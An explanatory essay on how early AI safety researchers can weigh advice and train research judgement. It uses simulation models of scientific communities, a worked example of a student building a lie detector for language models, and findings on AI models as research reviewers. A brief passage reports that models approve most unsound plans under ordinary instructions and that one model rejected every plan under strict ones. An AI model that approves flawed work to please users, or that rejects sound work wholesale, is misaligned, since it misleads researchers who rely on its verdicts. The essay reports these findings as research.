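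Competition for credit can help divide researchers between A and B. Suppose only the first person to solve the problem becomes famous. If all ten people work on A, each has about a 6 per cent chance of fame, but the first to move to B would have a 12 per cent chance. People would keep moving until seven were on A and three on B, which is nearly the best division. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises Kitcher's conclusion as the claim that fame-seeking scientists may make science more successful than pure truth-seekers would.

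A field could also benefit from having different kinds of researcher. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a landscape of possible approaches, where height represents the importance of what they would find. Followers prefer approaches that others have tried, and mavericks avoid them. In mixed groups, the mavericks made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon considered such groups ideal in many areas of research.

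Kevin Zollman (2007) modeled a community of researchers and found that it can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, but that it then takes longer to reach the right answer. Each researcher in the model repeatedly uses whichever of two methods currently looks better and shares the results with some of the others. If early results make the better method look bad and everybody hears about them, everybody may abandon it, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

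In a simplified version of the problem, four doctors each try a new treatment on ten patients. The new treatment really works 55 per cent of the time, and the old one 50 per cent. Each doctor will drop the new treatment if it seems to work less than half the time. If they pool their results, all four will drop it about 21 per cent of the time. If each looks only at their own patients, all four will drop it less than 1 per cent of the time, so at least one almost always keeps testing it. The disadvantage of working separately is that a worse treatment is also more likely to stay in use. If the new treatment really works only 45 per cent of the time, at least one of the doctors working separately will keep using it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the group that pools its results.

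Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited communication or strong convictions can keep a community working on several approaches long enough to identify the better one. When both are present, the disagreement never ends and the community fails to settle on the better method. Hinton recommends something close to both, since he tells beginners not to read too much and to hold on to their ideas when others object. One researcher who follows this advice may help the field, but the model gives a reason not to want everyone to follow it.

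*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested Zollman's model under a wider range of conditions and found that less communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the methods. In the example of the four doctors, if each had 250 patients instead of ten, the pooled group would wrongly drop the better treatment less than once in a thousand times. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that only robust results should guide real-world advice, and that reducing communication is a robustly poor recommendation.

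AI safety arguably does have few researchers and little data on its hardest questions. But in the models, every result is evidence about the right question, whereas a safety researcher may not know whether an experiment on a current AI system is evidence about future ones. Keeping researchers apart wouldn't fix that, and it would deprive juniors of the feedback they need most.

The case for variety holds up better than the case for isolation, since Kitcher's argument doesn't require anybody to know less. There are also gentler ways to get variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms help teams by keeping more solutions under consideration before the team agrees, whether through individual habit, imperfect communication or sparse social networks. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose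 members each copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. This suggests that students could each learn from any of several researchers who are clearly better than they are, instead of all learning from the most famous one.

A field can explore a variety of approaches without beginners having to trust their own intuitions. Ten students who defer to ten supervisors with different views will explore more approaches than ten independent students who have all read the same popular posts. A funder who wants more people working on a particular approach can also pay for that work, so that students don't have to take on all the risk of a long shot. The field needs somebody to attempt long shots, but that doesn't make any particular student's hunch more likely to be right.

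## How to weigh advice and train one's judgement

Suppose Hanna is in the first year of a doctorate in AI safety. She has built a lie detector for a language model, a small program meant to detect from the model's internal activity when the model is lying. It works on the model she built it for, and she wants to spend the next 26 weeks finding out whether such detectors still work after a developer trains the model further. Developers update their models often, so a detector that breaks with every update would be of little use.

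At a workshop, Hanna describes the plan to a famous researcher for about five minutes. He tells her that earlier detectors broke on updated models and that hers will too. He says she should always start with the largest model she can get. He adds that it matters more to study how one AI model can check another's work, which is what his own group does. Hanna still thinks her own project is much better than that.

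### Sorting the advice

The researcher has made four claims of different kinds, and Hanna should handle each one differently.

| What he said | Kind of claim | What Hanna can do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detectors broke on updated models | Fact | Ask which ones, and read the results |
| Hers will break too | Forecast | Weigh it against her own forecast |
| Start with the largest model | Method | Check that it suits her computing budget and deadline |
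| Models checking each other's work matters more | Value judgement | Ask for his reasons and decide whether she shares them |

The fact may be the most useful part of his advice, because once she has checked it she no longer has to trust him about it. Suppose he had two papers in mind, and both tested detectors on models retrained for completely different jobs. He was right about the papers, but the updates she wants to study are much milder, so the papers support his forecast less than he assumed.

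A value judgement can depend partly on a forecast. Hanna can separate the two by asking himself which result he would rather have if both projects were certain to succeed. If he picks the detector, his objection to it is about its chance of success.

His forecast should count for more if he has seen how similar projects turned out. If he has watched eight students try to build detectors that keep working after updates, he has had some chance to learn which ones do. His fame adds little if he has spent ten years on another problem and read two papers about detectors. Hanna can ask him how many projects like hers he has seen and how they went.

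She should also consider how well he knows her work. In five minutes, she didn't have time to mention that she once loaded a slightly newer version of the model by mistake and the detector still worked. Her supervisor is less famous but has seen her plots every week.

Finally, she should ask what people who followed his advice and failed think of it. They don't give talks at workshops, but she could write to a former member of his group who left research. That person might tell her that students there spend months waiting for time on the largest models. One conversation won't give her a failure rate, but it may reveal a way of failing she hadn't considered. She should put the same question to someone whose detector project failed.

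### Combining two forecasts

Hanna can combine the two opinions by putting them on one scale, where a positive number means her project would turn out better than his and a negative number means the opposite. Before considering either opinion, her estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, which means that two reasonable projects typically differ by about one unit. Her opinion is +2, and she takes his to be −0.5.

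Each estimate also needs an error variance, the average squared distance between that person's estimates and the truth. Hanna gives herself 4, so she expects to miss by about two units, and gives him 1.5. If their errors are independent and everything follows bell curves, the best estimate weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

(0/1 + 2/4 − 0.5/1.5) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/1.5) = 0.167 ÷ 1.917 ≈ +0.1.

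The variance of this estimate is 1 ÷ 1.917, or 0.52, so the chance that her project is the better one is about 55 per cent, which is too close to even to decide between the two.

Her enthusiasm counts for little. Even without his opinion, her +2 would have shrunk to +0.4, because someone whose estimates are usually off by two units will often feel that strongly about an ordinary project. His opinion makes his project the better choice only if his error variance is below 1.

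Choosing the variances is the hard part. If the correlation between a judge's estimates and the truth is a, the error variance on this scale is 1/a² − 1. The correlations of 0.51 to 0.57 estimated for single NeurIPS reviewers would give variances of roughly 2 to 3. The 1.5 used for the famous researcher is therefore generous, since he had only five minutes of conversation and the reviewers had finished papers to read. The choice hardly matters here, because any value from 0.7 to 3 leaves the answer between −0.1 and +0.2.

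If we leave out the starting point and compare only the two opinions, the formula gives his 73 per cent of the weight. People usually give advice less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that they moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice of advisers described as low in quality, 37 per cent for neutral ones and 48 per cent for good ones. This is often too little, because, as *Context of advice* explains, advice from someone at least as accurate as you are deserves at least as much weight as your own estimate. But people in such experiments typically estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, and usually don't meet the adviser. A student talking to one of the most famous people in her field may well give the advice too much weight.

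### Several advisers from one group

After the workshop, Hanna asks four other members of the famous researcher's group, and they all agree with him. If their errors were independent, five estimates of −0.5 would move the combined result to −0.25 and cut the chance that her project is better to 29 per cent. But all five read the same papers and watched the same detector fail last year.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If k advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, that smaller number is

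k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.6, Hanna's five advisers are worth about 1.5 independent ones. The combined result is almost exactly 0, so the four extra conversations have barely changed her answer. Asking more people from the group could never raise their worth above 1/0.6, or about 1.7 independent advisers, so she would learn more from two advisers whose errors are unrelated.

A researcher who asks five colleagues which of two projects to pursue can't measure how correlated their opinions are, but she can ask each of them for reasons. If all five mention the same failure from last year, their opinions rest on one piece of evidence. Someone from a group that uses different methods, or someone with no stake in either project, would probably tell her more.

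### When a pilot pays

Since the opinions leave Hanna near 50 per cent, she would do better to get evidence than to keep adjusting the weights. Suppose one in ten projects like hers succeeds, each takes 26 weeks, and she learns the outcome only at the end. If she did them one after another, she would spend an average of 26 ÷ 0.1 = 260 weeks, or five years, on each success.

Now suppose she can run a two-week pilot first. She writes a few hundred true and false statements by hand, trains a detector on a small model, trains that model further for a day and tests the detector again. Say that 80 per cent of good ideas pass such a pilot, and so do 30 per cent of bad ones. The share of all ideas that pass is

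0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

Each idea therefore takes her two weeks and, 35 per cent of the time, another 26, for an average of 11.1 weeks. Eight ideas in 100 pass the pilot and then succeed, so she needs 11.1 ÷ 0.08, or about 139 weeks, for each success. In three years she could test about 14 ideas instead of six, and her chance of at least one success would rise from 47 per cent to nearly 70.

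The pilot greatly improves the odds of picking a good idea, even though it is a rather poor test. An idea that passes still has only a 23 per cent chance of success, and the pilot rejects one good idea in five.

A longer or less informative pilot might not be worth running. If the pilot takes c weeks, the project takes T weeks, a share p of ideas are good, and the pilot passes a share s of good ideas and f of bad ones, it saves time when

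c < T × (1 − p) × (s − f).

The right side is the time the pilot saves by stopping bad projects. The table shows how far each number can change, with the others fixed, before Hanna's pilot stops saving time overall.

| What changes | The pilot stops paying |
|---|---|
| Length of the pilot (2 weeks) | Above 11.7 weeks |
| Length of the project (26 weeks) | Below 4.4 weeks |
| Share of ideas that are good (10%) | Above 85% |
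| Share of bad ideas that pass (30%) | Above 71% |

The calculation assumes that Hanna always has another idea to try. If new ideas are hard to find, discarding a good one is a bigger loss, but the two-week pilot would still be worthwhile unless each new idea took her about 48 weeks to find. In practice, a more likely problem is that the pilot runs too long. A student who spends three months improving a two-week test has used more time than the test could save.

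*Exploit or Explore?* simulated what would have happened if a set of real scientific labs had not explored, and found that their output and citations would have fallen substantially. This is some evidence that exploring helps in general, but it doesn't show how good Hanna's particular pilot is.

Hanna should decide in advance what counts as passing, and ask the famous researcher what result would change his mind. But she should look at the size of the effect as well as whether it passes. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI models propose small experiments and set a threshold for each before anyone ran it. Four of the proposals tested essentially the same idea. Three met their threshold of five percentage points and the fourth missed its threshold of eight, but all three AI reviewers thought all four results supported the idea.

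She also needs to know how much her results vary by chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well human experts and AI models designed experiments for the same machine learning problems. The strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much repeated runs differed, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. If Hanna's detector loses three points after the update but varies by five between identical runs, the pilot hasn't shown that the update did any damage.

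### Removing the largest uncertainties first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, turned the same reasoning into a general method. He used to start with the easiest part of a project. When he reached the hard part, he would find an obstacle that forced him to abandon the plan, which wasted most of his work on the easy parts. He advises starting with the part that yields the most information per unit of time, which means favouring parts that are likely to fail and parts that are quick.

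To compare parts, he estimates how fast each would reveal a failure. If a part takes t weeks and has a chance q of working, and failure is equally likely to appear at any moment, its failure rate is −ln(q) ÷ t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Hanna's project might break down like this:

| Part of the project | Weeks | Chance of working | Failure rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting thousands of true and false statements | 8 | 90% | 0.01 |
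| Getting the detector to survive an update on a small model | 2 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Repeating this on a large model | 16 | 55% | 0.04 |

There is about a 10 per cent chance that all three parts will work. If Hanna does them in the order of the table and stops at the first failure, the work will take 12.7 weeks on average, even if each failure appears only at the end of a part. If she starts with the small model, continues with the large one and collects the full set of statements last, it will take 6.1 weeks on average. If she followed the famous researcher's advice to start with the largest model, she would work for 16 weeks before learning whether the idea works at all.

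Hanna needs statements to test a detector, so her pilot uses a few hundred written by hand. Steinhardt recommends using shortcuts like this to get a rough idea of whether each part of a plan is feasible before carrying it out in full. He also recommends measuring a ceiling, the best result any version of the method could achieve. To measure it, Hanna could cheat by retraining the detector on the updated model. If even that version fails, the updated model may no longer contain the information she needs in a form her detector can use, and improving the original detector won't help.

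A failed test also needs an explanation. Steinhardt points out that one failed attempt usually rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. If Hanna's detector breaks because she chose the wrong layer of the network, she can try another, but if further training scrambles the signal everywhere, she has a reason to drop the whole approach. Steinhardt treats his own pessimism as a reason to look for an argument that an idea can't work, and if he doesn't find one, he often becomes more optimistic. Hanna could treat the researcher's pessimism the same way.

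Steinhardt says he made little progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes helped too. This is one successful person's account of his own success, so it deserves the same caution as Hamming's or Hinton's. But anyone can check the method's arithmetic, so it depends less on his authority than most advice does.

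### Olah's exercises

The pilot may settle what Hanna does this year, but she will face the same kind of choice many times. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests ways to get far more feedback than Hanna's own projects can provide, though it is worse than the feedback she would get from carrying out an idea.

His first exercise is to list some ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Shevlane's advice is similar, but this exercise is meant for learning from the ratings as well as for picking a project. Nanda suggests predicting a mentor's answer before hearing it, then working out what the mentor knew or noticed whenever the prediction is wrong. Hanna could do this with twenty ideas in an afternoon.

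The exercise trains her to predict her mentor, which helps only as far as the mentor is right. Safety researchers agreed little about unstarted proposals, so she could ask two mentors from different groups. She could also slip in a few ideas that somebody in her department has already tried but not published, to see how often the mentors' ratings match the results.

Olah also recommends watching what happens when other people try ideas you have had. This exercise uses real outcomes and includes ideas that Hanna decided not to pursue. But she will mostly hear about the attempts that worked. If 20 of her old ideas appear in papers and 18 succeeded, she can't conclude that 90 per cent of her ideas are good.

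Papers can also provide practice if, as Nanda suggests, the reader predicts their results before reading them. Similar practice worked for the language models that Wen's and Mule's teams trained, but it is unclear whether a person could learn much from the few hundred papers she reads in a year.

His other exercises are to interview researchers about how they choose problems, read the history of science, and criticise the taste of your own research community. Interviews and histories mostly feature people who succeeded, so they are more useful for finding approaches to try than rules to follow. In the criticism exercise, you recall how your community's taste has been wrong in the last few years, then make the strongest case for a neighbouring school that disagrees with it. Hanna might discover that her supervisor and the famous researcher share an assumption that a third group rejects, which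 would help her judge how independent their opinions are.

Olah warns against trying to pick a perfect problem before doing any research, and suggests helping with somebody else's project first. He says some doctoral students change their interests to suit their adviser and end up with compromises. He thinks they should either move to a group that shares their interests or wholeheartedly adopt their current group's interests for a while. He suggests that people who are stuck on one direction take a week or two every year or two to list the alternatives and ask what they would choose if they were starting again.

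He has not tested any of this formally. He thinks doing things like these has improved his own taste and has occasionally helped people he mentored, but he calls the article a rough note and says he is hardly an expert.

### Keeping a log of predictions

Logging predictions about single experiments gives faster and clearer feedback than any of these exercises. Before each experiment, Hanna writes down an event that will clearly either happen or not, such as "the detector will lose less than five points of accuracy", along with a probability and a reason. At one or two entries a week, she would have about 100 in a year or two.

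Suppose that after 100 predictions her log looks like this:

| Probability she stated | Number of predictions | Number that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 30% | 50 | 10 (20%) |

Hanna is overconfident, but she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Her Brier score is 0.225. Someone who always stated the overall rate of 40 per cent would score slightly worse, at 0.240. If Hanna had said 60 per cent whenever she felt 80 per cent sure, and 20 per cent whenever she felt 30 per cent sure, she would have scored 0.200. So she can improve her forecasts by correcting her numbers, without learning anything new about detectors.

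The log also protects her against errors in her memory. Like the people in Bem and McConnell's experiment, a researcher looking back over a year could easily come to believe that she had expected a surprising result all along.

A researcher can also get a good score by making easy predictions, and her choice of threshold affects how easy they are. In Kanke's experiments, the events predicted by AI models that set stricter tests happened in 25 per cent of sound experiments, compared with 52 per cent for models that set easier ones. A good score also doesn't show that she can choose projects well.

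The example of weather forecasters is encouraging, but there is little direct evidence that keeping a log makes someone a better researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments with AI offer a hint. When they made one model, Opus 5.0, reason much more between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.9 to 2.2, so there may have been no improvement. The model also searched the literature much more widely, so the predictions may not have caused any improvement there was.

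### AI models as a second opinion

Hanna can also ask an AI model, and it helps to separate the kinds of question here too. Current models are strongest at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each AI model with the best human attempt on each of eight problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same results with 2.3 times less computing time (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.4), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much.

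These problems came with a fast, reliable score, which Hanna's project lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. They did not test the choice of problem. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant, and one of the best rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Hanna could reasonably ask a model to design her pilot, but she should ask for repeated runs.

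Models are also good at producing lists of experiments. In Kanke's study, six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models were less useful for choosing among them. A model's top choice matched the one the judges valued most 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick, but there was no good evidence that it beat taking whichever experiment the model had written first. About 44 per cent of the proposals were obvious next steps, so other researchers who ask a model about the same paper may get the same suggestions. AI models made all the judgements, so the study doesn't show what human researchers would have thought of the proposals.

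If Hanna asks a model whether her plan is sound, the answer depends heavily on how she asks. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models research plans from 1,099 conference submissions, without the results, and compared the models' verdicts with the reviewers' soundness scores. The last two columns of the table show how a verdict should change her estimate if she initially thinks her plan has a 50 per cent chance of being sound.

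| Instructions to the model | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Chance of being sound if approved | Chance of being sound if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 55% | 24% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 65% | 44% |

When a model reviews a plan under ordinary instructions, its approval is almost no evidence that the plan is sound, but its rejection is a serious warning. Under strict instructions, models reject most sound plans too, so a rejection is only weak evidence against the plan. Nanda recommends telling a model that somebody else wrote the text and wants brutally honest criticism. This may produce more criticism, but a harsher verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. Hanna should ask for specific flaws, such as a missing comparison, and check each one herself.

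These figures are averages across models that vary a lot. Under strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, while Claude Opus 4.6 did better than it had with ordinary instructions. Newer models have replaced both. The reviewers had also read the full papers, including the results. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing results, the models still approved 64.8 per cent of those the researchers considered unsound.

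There is less reason to ask a model which problem to work on. The best model agreed only weakly with the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, although its score rose to 69 per cent when the two proposals addressed different questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals often matched the tasks and general methods in the published work, but rarely the concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the models' proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. That comparison somewhat favours the human ideas, since they had already led to finished papers.

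If Hanna wants several AI opinions, she should use models from different companies. Kanke found that models from the same company ranked more like each other than like other companies' models, so their errors are probably related, like those of the five advisers from one research group.
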